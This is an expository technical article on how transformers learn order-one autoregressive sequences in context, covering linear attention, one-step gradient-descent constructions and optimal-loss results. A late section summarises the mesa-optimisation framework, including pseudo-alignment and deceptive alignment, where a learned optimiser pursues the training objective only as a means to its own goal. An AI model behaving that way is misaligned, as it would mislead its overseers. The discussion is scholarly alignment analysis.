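# How transformers learn order-one autoregressive sequences in context

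## The prediction problem and the terms needed to follow it

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to adapt its predictions to information in its input without changing its weights. Researchers first noticed it in large language models. These are transformers, networks that read a sequence of items (tokens) and predict the next one. In-context learning is hard to study in language because nobody can write down the rule that generates a text. Some theorists therefore train or analyse small transformers on sequences generated by a short, known rule.

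Take two such sequences:

- 1, 2, 4, 8, …
- 64, 32, 16, 8, …

Suppose one sequence doubles at every step, another halves, and both have reached 8. The first continues to 16 and the second to 4, so no function of the last element alone can continue both. A model trained only on doubling sequences could store the factor 2 in its weights, but a model that has to continue either sequence, or one with a factor absent from its training data, must work out the factor from the earlier elements and then multiply the last element by it.

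### The process and the training loss

Both sequences are order-one autoregressive processes, AR(1) for short: the next element depends on the past only through the current element. When the elements are vectors of $d$ numbers, the rule is

$$s_{t+1} = W s_t,$$

with $W$ a $d \times d$ matrix. Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, call $W$ the context matrix and draw a new one for every sequence. In two dimensions one sequence might turn by 90 degrees at each step, from (1, 0) to (0, 1) to (−1, 0), while the next sequence turns by 10.

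Drawing a new $W$ for each sequence makes this a test of in-context learning. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) point out that a model cannot reach the minimal loss by memorising a single $W$ in its weights, because the next sequence has a different one. The weights must instead hold a procedure for finding $W$ from the sequence. The term "order one" is therefore slightly misleading, because the last element is enough for prediction only if $W$ is known, and otherwise every past transition is evidence about $W$.

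Training uses the next-token loss. The model is causal, meaning that its prediction at position $T$ depends on $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and on nothing later. Write $f_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. The loss is then

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{T=2}^{T_{\max}} \mathbb{E}_W \, \| f_\theta(s_1, \dots, s_T) - s_{T+1} \|^2 .$$

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* that the sum starts at $T = 2$ because a single element contains no transition to learn from. This is a population loss because the expectation is over the whole distribution of sequences instead of a finite sample. Language models train on the same kind of objective, with cross-entropy in place of squared error. $W$ is not a target in the loss, so if a trained model estimates it, the estimate is a by-product of predicting well.

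### Attention, with and without the softmax

Self-attention is the part of a transformer that lets tokens affect one another. Let $e_t$ be the token at position $t$. A self-attention layer multiplies $e_t$ by three weight matrices to get a query $q_t = W_Q e_t$, a key $k_t = W_K e_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V e_t$. To update position $t$, the layer computes scores by taking the dot product of $q_t$ with every key up to that position. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The layer then outputs the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix.

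A causal mask restricts the sum to positions $t' \le t$. Most layers run several such computations (heads) in parallel, each with its own matrices, and add the results. A residual connection usually adds the layer's input to its output. Full transformers follow each attention layer with a small network, the multilayer perceptron, which acts on each token separately. Only attention combines information from different tokens.

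Dot products carry no information about order. Shuffling the 1, 2 and 4 that come before the 8 leaves the output at the last position unchanged, although the transitions are now different. A positional encoding can supply the order. Sander and colleagues use one that multiplies each score by a learnable number $P_{t,t'}$, which depends only on the two positions. Alternatively, the tokens themselves can encode the order. An augmented token $(0, s_t, s_{t-1})$ holds an empty slot for the prediction, the current element and the previous one.

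Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the scores as they are. The output at position $t$ then regroups:

$$\sum_{t' \le t} (k_{t'}^\top q_t)\, v_{t'} = \Big( \sum_{t' \le t} v_{t'} k_{t'}^\top \Big) q_t .$$

The bracket is a matrix that the layer builds from the context and applies to the current query, which is close to estimating $W$ and then using it. Despite the layer's name, its output is a nonlinear function of the input, as Zheng and colleagues stress, because the bracket contains products of tokens.

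Engineers like linear attention, which omits the softmax, for its speed. It is also useful for theory because the prediction becomes a polynomial in the elements of the sequence, so the expected loss can be written in terms of moments of the data. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, justify using the simpler layer because it is easier to analyse and can still learn linear models from its input. Sander and colleagues found no natural expression for the minimum of the loss with a softmax, even for sequences of single numbers.

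The choice also changes what one layer can do. For the two opening sequences, a single softmax head that uses position only in its scores outputs a fixed multiple $b$ of a weighted average of the elements so far. $b$ must be at least 2 to reach 16 from elements no larger than 8, but at most ½ to reach 4 from elements no smaller than 8, so no value works for both. Adding a residual connection doesn't help, because $b$ would then have to be positive for the first sequence and negative for the second. Sander and colleagues saw a related problem in training, where a softmax kept their one-layer models from learning the rule when the context matrices commute. This argument applies only to single layers acting on raw elements, not to the many stacked softmax layers of transformers in use.

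### Least squares and one gradient step

Stay with single numbers, so that $W$ is a number $w$. Every transition in the sequence is an example with input $s_t$ and answer $s_{t+1}$, and a candidate $w$ has the total squared error

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (s_{t+1} - w s_t)^2 .$$

This is the inner objective. It concerns one sequence and one unknown, $w$, whereas the training loss concerns all sequences and the transformer's weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the least-squares estimator,

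$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_t s_{t+1} s_t}{\sum_t s_t^2} .$$

For 1, 2, 4, 8 this is 42/21 = 2. For 64, 32, 16, 8 it is 2688/5376 = ½. With vectors the formula keeps its shape, and Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, write it as

$$\hat{W} = \Big( \sum_t s_{t+1} s_t^\top \Big) \Big( \sum_t s_t s_t^\top \Big)^{-1} .$$

The second sum, averaged over the sequence, is the state covariance, which measures how far the states spread in each direction. Its inverse exists only once the states span all $d$ dimensions.

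Gradient descent avoids the division. At $w = 0$, the slope of $L$ is $-\sum_t s_{t+1} s_t$, so one downhill step of size $\eta$ from there gives the estimate $w_1 = \eta \sum_t s_{t+1} s_t$. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma obtain the same expression for ordinary regression in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023), where it is $\eta$ times the sum of each answer multiplied by its input.

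The weakness of the single step is that it multiplies the least-squares numerator by a fixed $\eta$ instead of by $1/\sum_t s_t^2$. The estimate for the doubling sequence is correct when $\eta = 1/21$, but the same value gives an estimate of 128 instead of ½ for the halving sequence.

The step matters here because the sum $\sum_t s_{t+1} s_t^\top$ has the same form as the bracket in linear attention. With augmented tokens, one linear layer can compute it. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) had already shown this match for separate input-answer pairs.

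### What counts as learning the rule in context

Sander and colleagues give a definition that does not commit to least squares, to gradient descent or to any other method. A trained transformer learns the process autoregressively in context if its prediction splits into two stages. First an in-context map $\Gamma$ turns the sequence into a matrix $\gamma$. Then a prediction map multiplies $\gamma$ by a single element $s_\tau$ of the sequence. For the product to come out as $s_{T+1}$, the matrix has to satisfy

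$$\gamma \approx W^{\,T+1-\tau} .$$

In their results, $\tau$ is either the last position or the one before it. Given 1, 2, 4, 8, a model of the first type estimates 2 and multiplies it by the last term, 8. A model of the second type estimates $2^2 = 4$ and multiplies it by the term before it, 4. Both predict 16, so we cannot tell them apart from the output alone.

Every model's prediction can be factorised this way, because any output $y$ equals the matrix $y s_\tau^\top / \|s_\tau\|^2$ times $s_\tau$. The definition is restrictive only because it also requires $\gamma$ to be close to a power of the true $W$. For vectors, this is a stronger requirement than predicting the next element correctly, because many matrices map $s_T$ to the correct next element but are wrong in every other direction.

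### Why a linear recurrent network fails

The same paper has a short argument for why attention suits this task. A recurrent network reads one element at a time and carries a hidden state forward. In the simplest linear version, two fixed matrices $A$ and $B$ update the state, and the output after $t$ elements is

$$y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} A^{t-k} B\, W^{k-1} s_1 ,$$

while the correct answer is $W^t s_1$. Sander and colleagues observe that $A$ and $B$ would have to depend on $W$ for the two to agree, and they cannot, since $W$ changes with every sequence.

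With single numbers and $t = 2$, the network outputs $(AB + Bw)s_1$ and the target is $w^2 s_1$. The output is linear in $w$ and the target is quadratic, so they can match for at most two values of $w$. A larger hidden state does not help, because the output is still a fixed linear combination of the elements.

For some distributions, linear forecasting fails completely. Let $w$ be drawn uniformly from the unit circle in the complex plane, and let the sequence start at 1. The elements are then powers of $w$, and different powers are uncorrelated, so the best linear forecast of the next element is zero, whatever the earlier elements were.

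Sander and colleagues state their conclusion more broadly, as a weakness of recurrent networks that do not relate tokens to one another, but the algebra covers only the plain linear network. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023), recurrent networks with gates, which multiply signals together, learned the same solution as linear self-attention on an in-context regression task. *Learning in the Recurrent State* (2024) describes a linear recurrent network that can perform in-context gradient descent on linear regression by storing products of neighbouring inputs in a matrix-valued state and multiplying that state by the next query. Linear attention can also run as a recurrence, adding $v_t k_t^\top$ to its state at each step. The task therefore requires multiplication between elements of the sequence, which plain linear recurrence lacks. The two papers on recurrent networks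 do not study AR(1) sequences, however, so they show that the argument applies narrowly but not how well such networks would predict these sequences.

### Independent pairs and dependent sequences

Much of the theory of in-context learning is about a related task, regression on independent pairs. Zhang and colleagues define the prompt as $(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_N, y_N, x_{\text{query}})$, where $y_i = h(x_i)$ for a function $h$ that is new in each prompt. The inputs are drawn independently from a single distribution, and the model has to predict $h(x_{\text{query}})$.

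An AR(1) sequence resembles the same problem with $x_i = s_i$ and $y_i = s_{i+1}$, except that each element is both the label of one example and the input to the next. *Transformers as Algorithms* (Li, Ildiz and colleagues, 2023) treats the two kinds of prompt in parallel, with the next state as the label of the current one.

The model therefore has to form the pairs itself, and the pairs overlap. von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from dynamical systems, then gave them regression prompts laid out as $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The models also paired each $y_i$ with the unrelated $x_{i+1}$, which added $n - 1$ false examples to the $n$ true ones. As the number of examples grew, the error rose briefly before it fell, and it ended higher than it needed to be. Least squares on the same overlapping pairs gave a similar curve, so the pairing explains both effects without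 any other defect in the transformer.

The other consequence is that the covariance of the inputs depends on the task, because $W$ generates the inputs as well as the answers. With independent pairs, the inputs have the same covariance whatever the task is, so an attention layer can store the inverse of that covariance in its weights during training. Cole and colleagues explain why this fails for a dynamical system. In a scalar sequence with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ at each step, the variance of the elements settles at $\sigma^2/(1-w^2)$, which is about $1.3\sigma^2$ for $w = 0.5$ and about $5.3\sigma^2$ for $w = 0.9$. The inverse differs by a factor of about four between the two sequences, so no single stored value suits both.

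It helps to separate this from mere correlation between the inputs. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, study an in-between case: regression prompts whose inputs resemble their neighbours, though the task has no influence on them. When the query is independent of the rest, a linear-attention model with $\ell$ correlated examples performs like one with

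$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent examples. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise in the answers, and $k_2$ measures the correlation, from 1 for none upwards. Without noise, $k_2 = 3$ cuts the prompt to a third of its nominal length. The derivation assumes high dimension and correlations that are short compared with the prompt.

Correlation of that sort means the model needs more examples, which a longer prompt can supply. The dependence of the inputs on $W$ is a different problem, because more data does not correct a wrong stored covariance. When Letey and colleagues let the query correlate with the context too, as the last element of an AR(1) sequence does, the error fell much further for softmax attention than for linear attention. They do not yet have a theory for the softmax advantage, but it is a reason to be careful with conclusions about sequential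 data that rest on linear attention alone.

### Which matrices the proofs allow

Most of the exact results hold for a restricted family of context matrices. The first restriction is that $W$ preserves the length of vectors, as a rotation does. Without noise, a factor of 0.9 per step leaves about half a per cent of the original signal after 50 steps, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by more than 100. Length-preserving matrices (orthogonal for real numbers, unitary for complex numbers) avoid both problems, so long sequences stay usable. Cole and colleagues can instead take eigenvalues strictly between 0 and 1, because fresh noise at every step keeps their sequences from shrinking to zero.

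The single gradient step is also more accurate than it was above when length is preserved. If $|w| = 1$ and $s_1 = 1$, then $\sum_t |s_t|^2 = T - 1$ for every $w$, and a step of size $1/(T-1)$ recovers $w$ exactly. With several coordinates the step is no longer exact, because the off-diagonal entries of the state covariance still vary with $W$.

The second restriction is that all the matrices in the family commute, meaning the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Commuting unitary matrices share a basis of eigenvectors. In that basis every $W$ is diagonal, with entries $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ of absolute value 1, and the problem separates into $d$ scalar sequences, each with its own factor. This leaves $d$ unknowns instead of $d^2$. The complex numbers mostly keep the notation compact, since multiplying by $e^{i\theta}$ rotates the plane by the angle $\theta$.

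Sander and colleagues call commutativity a strong assumption. They defend it partly by arguing that some restriction is unavoidable in high dimension, where a sequence shorter than $d$ cannot determine an arbitrary $W$. Zheng and colleagues make the same assumption and present it as the natural extension of linear regression. But it makes the task much easier, because the eigenvectors are the same in every sequence. A model can learn them once and store them in its weights, so it only has to find the eigenvalues in context instead of a full matrix.

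The set-ups differ in other ways as well, and some of the differences affect the results:

| Work | Context matrix $W$ | Noise | First element | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues | Commuting, orthogonal or unitary; general orthogonal in experiments | None | All ones | Augmented, or $s_t$ alone |
| Zheng and colleagues | Diagonal and unitary | None | Random, from a distribution under study | Augmented |
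| von Oswald and colleagues | Random orthogonal | Gaussian | Random Gaussian | $s_t$ alone; augmented for linear-attention models |
| Cole and colleagues | Eigenvalues between fixed bounds inside (0, 1) | Gaussian | Zero | Current and previous element, with two empty slots |

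## How one attention layer can carry out a gradient step on its own input

A single linear attention layer can estimate $W$ from a sequence and apply the estimate to the last element, provided that each token already holds two neighbouring elements. von Oswald and colleagues proved this by writing down weights that do it. Their starting point is the inner objective, which for vectors is

$$L(W) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \| s_{t+1} - W s_t \|^2 .$$

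### The gradient step as a weighted sum

Each transition contributes to the gradient of $L$ the negative of its prediction error times its input. Over the whole sequence this gives

$$\nabla L(W) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (s_{t+1} - W s_t)\, s_t^\top .$$

The candidate $W = 0$ predicts zero for everything, so its error on each transition is the whole of $s_{t+1}$. One downhill step of size $\eta$ from there gives the estimate

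$$W_1 = -\eta \nabla L(0) = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} s_{t+1} s_t^\top .$$

To predict the next element, multiply the estimate by the current one:

$$W_1 s_T = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (s_t^\top s_T)\, s_{t+1} .$$

The right-hand side no longer contains a matrix. It is a sum over past transitions in which each next element $s_{t+1}$ is weighted by the dot product of $s_t$ with the current element $s_T$. The weight is large and positive when $s_t$ points in a similar direction to $s_T$, negative when it points in the opposite direction, and zero when the two are at right angles. Linear attention computes a sum of this form if $s_T$ is the query, $s_t$ the key and $s_{t+1}$ the value.

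The accuracy of the estimate depends on where the sequence has been. Without noise, $s_{t+1} = W s_t$, so

$$W_1 = \eta\, W C, \qquad C = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} s_t s_t^\top .$$

$C$ is the state covariance before division by the number of transitions. The step recovers $W$ exactly if $\eta C$ is the identity matrix.

### Weights that compute the sum

A layer cannot compute this sum when the tokens are raw elements, because attention takes the key and the value from the same token, and the key $s_t$ and the value $s_{t+1}$ are at different positions. The augmented token $e_t = (0, s_t, s_{t-1})$ solves this problem by storing a complete transition, with the input $s_{t-1}$ in the last slot and the answer $s_t$ in the middle slot.

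Let $W_O$ be the layer's output matrix. The construction sets two products of weight matrices, written here in $d \times d$ blocks:

$$W_K^\top W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \eta I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The first product compares the middle slot of the current token with the last slot of an earlier one, so the score between positions $T$ and $t$ is $s_{t-1}^\top s_T$. The second takes the middle slot of the earlier token, multiplies it by $\eta$ and writes it into the empty slot. Adding up positions 2 to $T$ gives

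$$\eta \sum_{t=2}^{T} (s_{t-1}^\top s_T)\, s_t ,$$

which is $W_1 s_T$ with the index shifted by one. The residual connection then adds this to the token already there. The result is $(W_1 s_T,\ s_T,\ s_{T-1})$, with the prediction in the slot that was empty and the other two slots unchanged.

The sum starts at position 2 because the first element has no predecessor. The causal mask limits the sum at each position to the transitions seen so far. The same weights therefore take a gradient step on a separate inner objective at every position, in parallel.

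Von Oswald and colleagues state the result for any starting matrix $W_0$, not only zero, with $W_0 s_t$ in the first slot of each token. The top row of the second product becomes $(0,\ \eta I,\ -\eta W_0)$, so the value is $\eta(s_t - W_0 s_{t-1})$, which is $\eta$ times the error of $W_0$ on that transition. The layer's output is then $(W_0 - \eta \nabla L(W_0))\, s_T$. A nonzero start is useful if the context matrices cluster around a nonzero matrix. For example, if every sequence turned by only a few degrees per step, the identity would be a better first guess than zero. $W_0$ has to be the same for all sequences because it is part of the trained weights.

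### A rotation by 90 degrees

Suppose a sequence starts at $(1, 0)$ and turns by 90 degrees at each step. After four transitions it is back at $(1, 0)$, and the four inputs were $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. Two inputs lie on each axis, and flipping the sign of $s_t$ doesn't change $s_t s_t^\top$, so $C = 2I$. With $\eta = \tfrac12$ the estimate is exactly $W$.

The attention layer computes this prediction without forming $W$. Its query is $(1,0)$, and the scores against the four inputs are 1, 0, −1 and 0. The first input led to $(0,1)$ and the third to $(0,-1)$, so the weighted sum is $(0,1) - (0,-1) = (0,2)$. Multiplying by $\tfrac12$ gives $(0,1)$, the correct next element. The negative score is needed because the third input points in the opposite direction from the query. The rule is linear, so negating the output of that transition gives the correct next element. Softmax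 weights are never negative, so one softmax head with the same values could not negate that output.

The same step size does less well at other lengths:

| Transitions seen | Current element | Diagonal of $C$ | Prediction with $\eta = \tfrac12$ | Correct next element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1, 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | 1, 1 | (0, −½) | (0, −1) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 2, 1 | (½, 0) | (1, 0) |
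| 4 | (1, 0) | 2, 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 5 | (0, 1) | 3, 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 6 | (−1, 0) | 3, 3 | (0, −1½) | (0, −1) |

After one transition, the layer predicts zero because the only input so far, $(1,0)$, is orthogonal to the current element, $(0,1)$. For least squares, that transition fixes the first column of $W$ but leaves the second free, and the minimum-norm fit also predicts zero. The transition would be enough to determine $W$ if it were known to be a rotation, but neither method uses that constraint.

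From the second transition on, the direction is right and only the length is wrong, at first too short and later too long. The correct step size would be about $2/(T-1)$, which shrinks as the sequence grows, but $\eta$ is fixed in the weights. A layer that has to predict at every position can therefore only use a compromise value of $\eta$.

The 90-degree rotation is also an easy example because it visits both axes equally. If the sequence instead turns by 10 degrees at each step, the first four inputs lie at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and $C$ scales vectors by 3.85 along their average direction but by only 0.15 at right angles to it. The current element is at 40 degrees and the next one should be at 50. With $\eta = \tfrac12$, the gradient step predicts a vector at 26 degrees with 1.75 times the correct length. Least squares would find $W$ exactly from the first two transitions, because it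 multiplies by the inverse of $C$, which undoes the scaling.

### What the construction proves

The match between the layer and the gradient step is an algebraic identity, so it holds for every sequence, including noisy ones and ones that no linear rule produced. It therefore does not guarantee that the step predicts well, as the 10-degree rotation shows.

The construction also shows only that suitable weights exist. The same layer has countless other possible settings, and the algebra does not show why training on next-token prediction should lead to these. That requires a separate argument about training. Zheng and colleagues prove that training converges to the gradient step under a condition on the data, but that in general the trained layer does not perform plain gradient descent on this objective.

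The construction also assumes that its input tokens are already augmented. A language model receives individual tokens that have not been paired, so the result would have little relevance to ordinary transformers unless they could form the pairs themselves.

### Where the augmented tokens come from

Sander and colleagues prove that one layer of softmax attention with two heads can build the augmented tokens from raw elements as accurately as desired, though not exactly. Both heads compute their scores from positions alone. One gives a high score to the current position and copies $s_t$ into the middle slot, while the other does the same for the previous position and copies $s_{t-1}$ into the last slot. Their outputs sum to the augmented token $(0, s_t, s_{t-1})$.

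The copy is approximate because a softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, but moderate scores are enough to come close. In a sequence of 50, a score of 10 for the wanted position and 0 for the rest puts 99.8 per cent of the weight on the wanted position. The first position has no predecessor, so the second head can only copy $s_1$ again. This would add a false transition from $s_1$ to itself, unless the model treats the first token separately.

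A single softmax head that scores by position alone cannot continue both the doubling and the halving sequence, but it can copy the previous element, which is always one place back whatever the rule. The linear layer after the softmax layer can then multiply elements together.

Sander and colleagues still call it a strong assumption that earlier layers will form these tokens. Their lemma, like the gradient construction, shows only that suitable weights exist.

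von Oswald and colleagues looked for the copying step in trained models. They trained transformers with seven softmax attention layers, multilayer perceptrons and layer normalisation (a rescaling of each token's activations) on sequences of 50 raw elements with ten dimensions each. They then fitted linear probes to the output of the first attention layer. A linear probe is a linear map, fitted after training, that tries to recover some quantity from a network's activations. At position 50 the probe recovered element 49 almost perfectly, and its error rose quickly for elements further back.

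A probe can mislead if it could recover the quantity even without the first layer. That is unlikely here because $W$ is a fresh random rotation or reflection in each sequence, so a fixed linear map cannot recover element 49 from element 50 alone. The first layer must have moved information about element 49 to element 50's position.

The attention weights are consistent with the probe results. Averaged over 2,048 sequences, almost all of the first layer's attention weight was on the current and previous positions. Von Oswald and colleagues also measured how sensitive the first layer's output is to small changes in each input element, and found it most sensitive to changes at the same two positions.

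How far back the transformer copied depended on the task. In another experiment, it received only a five-dimensional measurement of a 15-dimensional hidden state, so one previous element was no longer enough to predict the next. The probe then recovered elements 46 to 49. This is consistent with the transformer copying the elements the regression requires, but not with it always copying only the previous one.

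None of these measurements shows directly that the later layers use the copied element, but a replacement experiment by von Oswald and colleagues comes somewhat closer. They fitted a linear attention layer to reproduce the outputs of one softmax layer in a trained transformer, then replaced the softmax layer with it. The substitute worked well for the later layers once the elements had enough dimensions, but not for the first layer. The model therefore depends on something the first layer does with its softmax, and near-exact copying is the obvious candidate. The same copying step is the first half of an induction head, the circuit that finds earlier occurrences of a symbol and reads what followed them.

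### What a single trained layer does

To test the construction itself, von Oswald and colleagues supplied the augmented tokens and trained a single layer of linear attention with two heads. The model had no perceptron, embedding layers or positional encoding. Each sequence had 50 elements generated by a random orthogonal $W$. They trained the model for at most 10,000 steps and repeated the training with five random seeds.

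Von Oswald and colleagues compared the trained layer with one gradient step on the inner objective, with the step size tuned for the lowest loss. During training, the layer's test loss converged to that of the gradient step, and the two improved in the same way as the context grew. A gradient step with a learned starting matrix $W_0$ and a learned step size matched the layer's outputs perfectly. They liken the result to model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a network's starting weights so that a few gradient steps adapt them to a new task.

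Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights, because two models can have the same loss and still compute different things. They compared the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $W_O W_V$ rather than individual matrices, since many different key and query matrices have the same product and give the same layer. In the trained layer, these products consisted mainly of blocks close to multiples of the identity, arranged as in the construction. The researchers replaced each block by its average diagonal value times the identity and set everything else to zero. They then trained the layer again from the same starting weights and took the midpoint between its products and the simplified ones. The midpoint performed almost as well as the trained layer. This is better evidence of a shared solution than matching losses, because averaging two networks that solve a problem in unrelated ways usually gives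 a bad network.

The trained weights closely match the construction, but they also contain a fainter pattern that is not part of it. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this pattern to a slightly modified inner objective.

They then trained the layer on context matrices with eigenvalues between 0.3 and 0.9, so that sequences tended to shrink, and it again matched one gradient step. The gradient step therefore does not depend on matrices that preserve length. About 2 per cent of these sequences still reached very large values, which they clipped to the range from −2 to 2.

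In a control experiment, every sequence shared one fixed $W$ and only the starting element changed. A single layer then did far better than a gradient step, and its weights showed much less of the regular block structure. The models predicted accurately from very early in the sequence, before the context contained much information about $W$, because they had stored $W$ in their weights. The gradient step appeared when $W$ varied from one sequence to the next, so training linear attention on linear sequences does not automatically produce it.

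One layer of linear attention without a perceptron can compute very little. Apart from the token that the residual connection passes through, each output is a sum of products of three token entries, one each from the query, the key and the value. Few functions that simple can predict the next element for an unknown $W$ at all, and the gradient step is the natural one. The experiment shows that training reliably produces this step in this setting, but it does not show that training would do so if an equally available alternative existed. A layer built to solve least squares exactly does much better on the same data, so the single step reflects the limits of the linear layer more than the best way to do the task.

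### Two senses of mesa-optimisation

von Oswald and colleagues call this behaviour mesa-optimisation. They take the word from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where it has a broader meaning and a different purpose.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or similar for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training by gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through possible weights for a low loss. They call it the base optimiser and its loss the base objective. When the trained network is itself an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level below.

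The definition concerns what happens inside a system, not how it behaves. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but doesn't search for anything, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, accurate predictions alone cannot show that a transformer is a mesa-optimiser, so the comparison of weights is stronger evidence than the matching loss curves.

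Hubinger and colleagues worry about safety because programmers choose only the base objective. The mesa-objective can be anything that happened to do well in training. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned. They call the task of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem.

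In the work on AR(1) sequences, a mesa-optimiser is a trained model whose forward pass carries out an optimisation. It searches over candidate matrices $W$, and the quantity it optimises, called the inner objective, is the squared error on the transitions in the current sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues use the prefix "mesa" to indicate that the model learned this procedure in training and that nobody built it in. They present their models as a concrete toy case of what Hubinger and colleagues described, and they say the phenomenon still needs study outside such controlled settings.

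It is doubtful that a single layer meets the 2019 definition. The layer takes the gradient at one fixed starting point and compares no candidates, so it barely searches, and the value of $L$ never appears among its activations. It computes only the sum $\eta \sum_t (s_t^\top s_T)\, s_{t+1}$. An older description of this sum is Hebbian learning, in which a network strengthens the association between patterns that occur together. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves mention this interpretation, which needs no objective. The case for calling the process optimisation is stronger in deeper models, where further layers refine the result.

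The two objectives can still diverge in the toy setting. The training loss measures the error on the next element, while the inner objective measures the error on transitions already seen. Reducing the inner error helps reduce the training loss only when every neighbouring pair in the sequence follows the same rule. In the regression prompts with overlapping pairs, some pairs did not follow the rule, and the models fitted those false pairs as well. This is a milder form of the red-door problem, in which a model keeps using a procedure that served the training objective on the training data, even on data where the procedure serves that objective less well.

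But the only harm here is a worse prediction. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser models the training objective and pursues it only as a means to its own objective. That requires a system that can represent its own training and has an objective that extends beyond the current input. The estimate of $W$ has neither property, because the layer computes it from the elements of one sequence and starts again from the same $W_0$ on the next.

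## Whether training finds that gradient step

A layer that can take a gradient step on its own input will not necessarily learn to do so. Other weights might predict better, or training might never arrive at the best ones. It helps to separate three claims:

- Some setting of the weights carries out the gradient step.
- That setting has the lowest training loss.
- Gradient descent on the training loss reaches that setting.

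Von Oswald and colleagues proved by construction that a transformer layer can implement the gradient step. Sander and colleagues proved that this step has the lowest loss within a restricted family of layers. Zheng and colleagues proved that training reaches it from a particular kind of starting point, for some distributions of sequences but not for others.

### The weights with the lowest loss

With augmented tokens, only six of the 18 blocks in $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $W_O W_V$ affect the prediction. The first slot of every input token is empty, and only the first slot of the output counts. Sander and colleagues make each of the six blocks a multiple of the identity, which leaves six numbers to choose:

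$$W_K^\top W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & a_1 I & a_2 I \\ 0 & a_3 I & a_4 I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & b_1 I & b_2 I \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The construction is the case $a_3 = 1$ and $b_1 = \eta$, with the other four at zero.

Their sequences have no noise and always start at the all-ones vector. The context matrices are commuting and unitary, written here in diagonal form, with independent entries $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ spread uniformly over the unit circle. Under these assumptions, their Proposition 2 puts the lowest loss at

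$$a_1 + a_4 = 0, \qquad a_2 = b_2 = 0, \qquad a_3 b_1 = \frac{1}{R + d - 1} ,$$

where $R$ is the sum of $T^2$ divided by the sum of $T$, both taken over the lengths from 2 to $T_{\max}$. The layer then takes one gradient step from $W = 0$ with step size $\eta = a_3 b_1$. Only the product matters, since doubling $a_3$ and halving $b_1$ gives the same predictions. $a_1$ and $a_4$ don't have to be zero because they multiply two dot products, $s_t$ with $s_T$ and $s_{t-1}$ with $s_{T-1}$, which are equal when $W$ preserves lengths and angles.

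The proof relies on the average of $\lambda^k$ over the unit circle being zero unless $k = 0$. After an all-ones start, coordinate $i$ of $s_t$ is $\lambda_i^{t-1}$, so the squared error is a sum of products of powers of the $\lambda_i$, and most of them average to zero. The unwanted weights contribute a separate term that is never negative, so the best they can do is cancel or vanish. The remaining loss is a quadratic in the step size:

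$$d \sum_{T=2}^{T_{\max}} \big( \eta^2 (T^2 + (d-1)T) - 2\eta T + 1 \big) .$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the formula for $a_3 b_1$. The term $(d-1)T$ is the interference from the other coordinates, which matters less as the sequence gets longer.

For long sequences the best step size approaches $3/(2T_{\max})$. At length $T$, the part of the prediction that comes from the right coordinate is $\eta T$ times the correct value, so the ideal step would be about $1/T$. The best compromise between lengths is right at two thirds of the maximum length and half as large again as it should be at the end. With $T_{\max} = 50$ and $d = 5$, the exact formula gives 0.0265, against 0.03 from the approximation. (The formula counts $T$ transitions in $T$ elements because the proof extends each sequence one step backwards, to $W^{-1} s_1$. This makes no difference in the limit.)

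The result only compares layers within the six-number family, because Sander and colleagues impose the diagonal blocks throughout training. It does not show whether a layer outside the family would do better, or whether training would stay inside the family without that constraint.

### The convergence theorem

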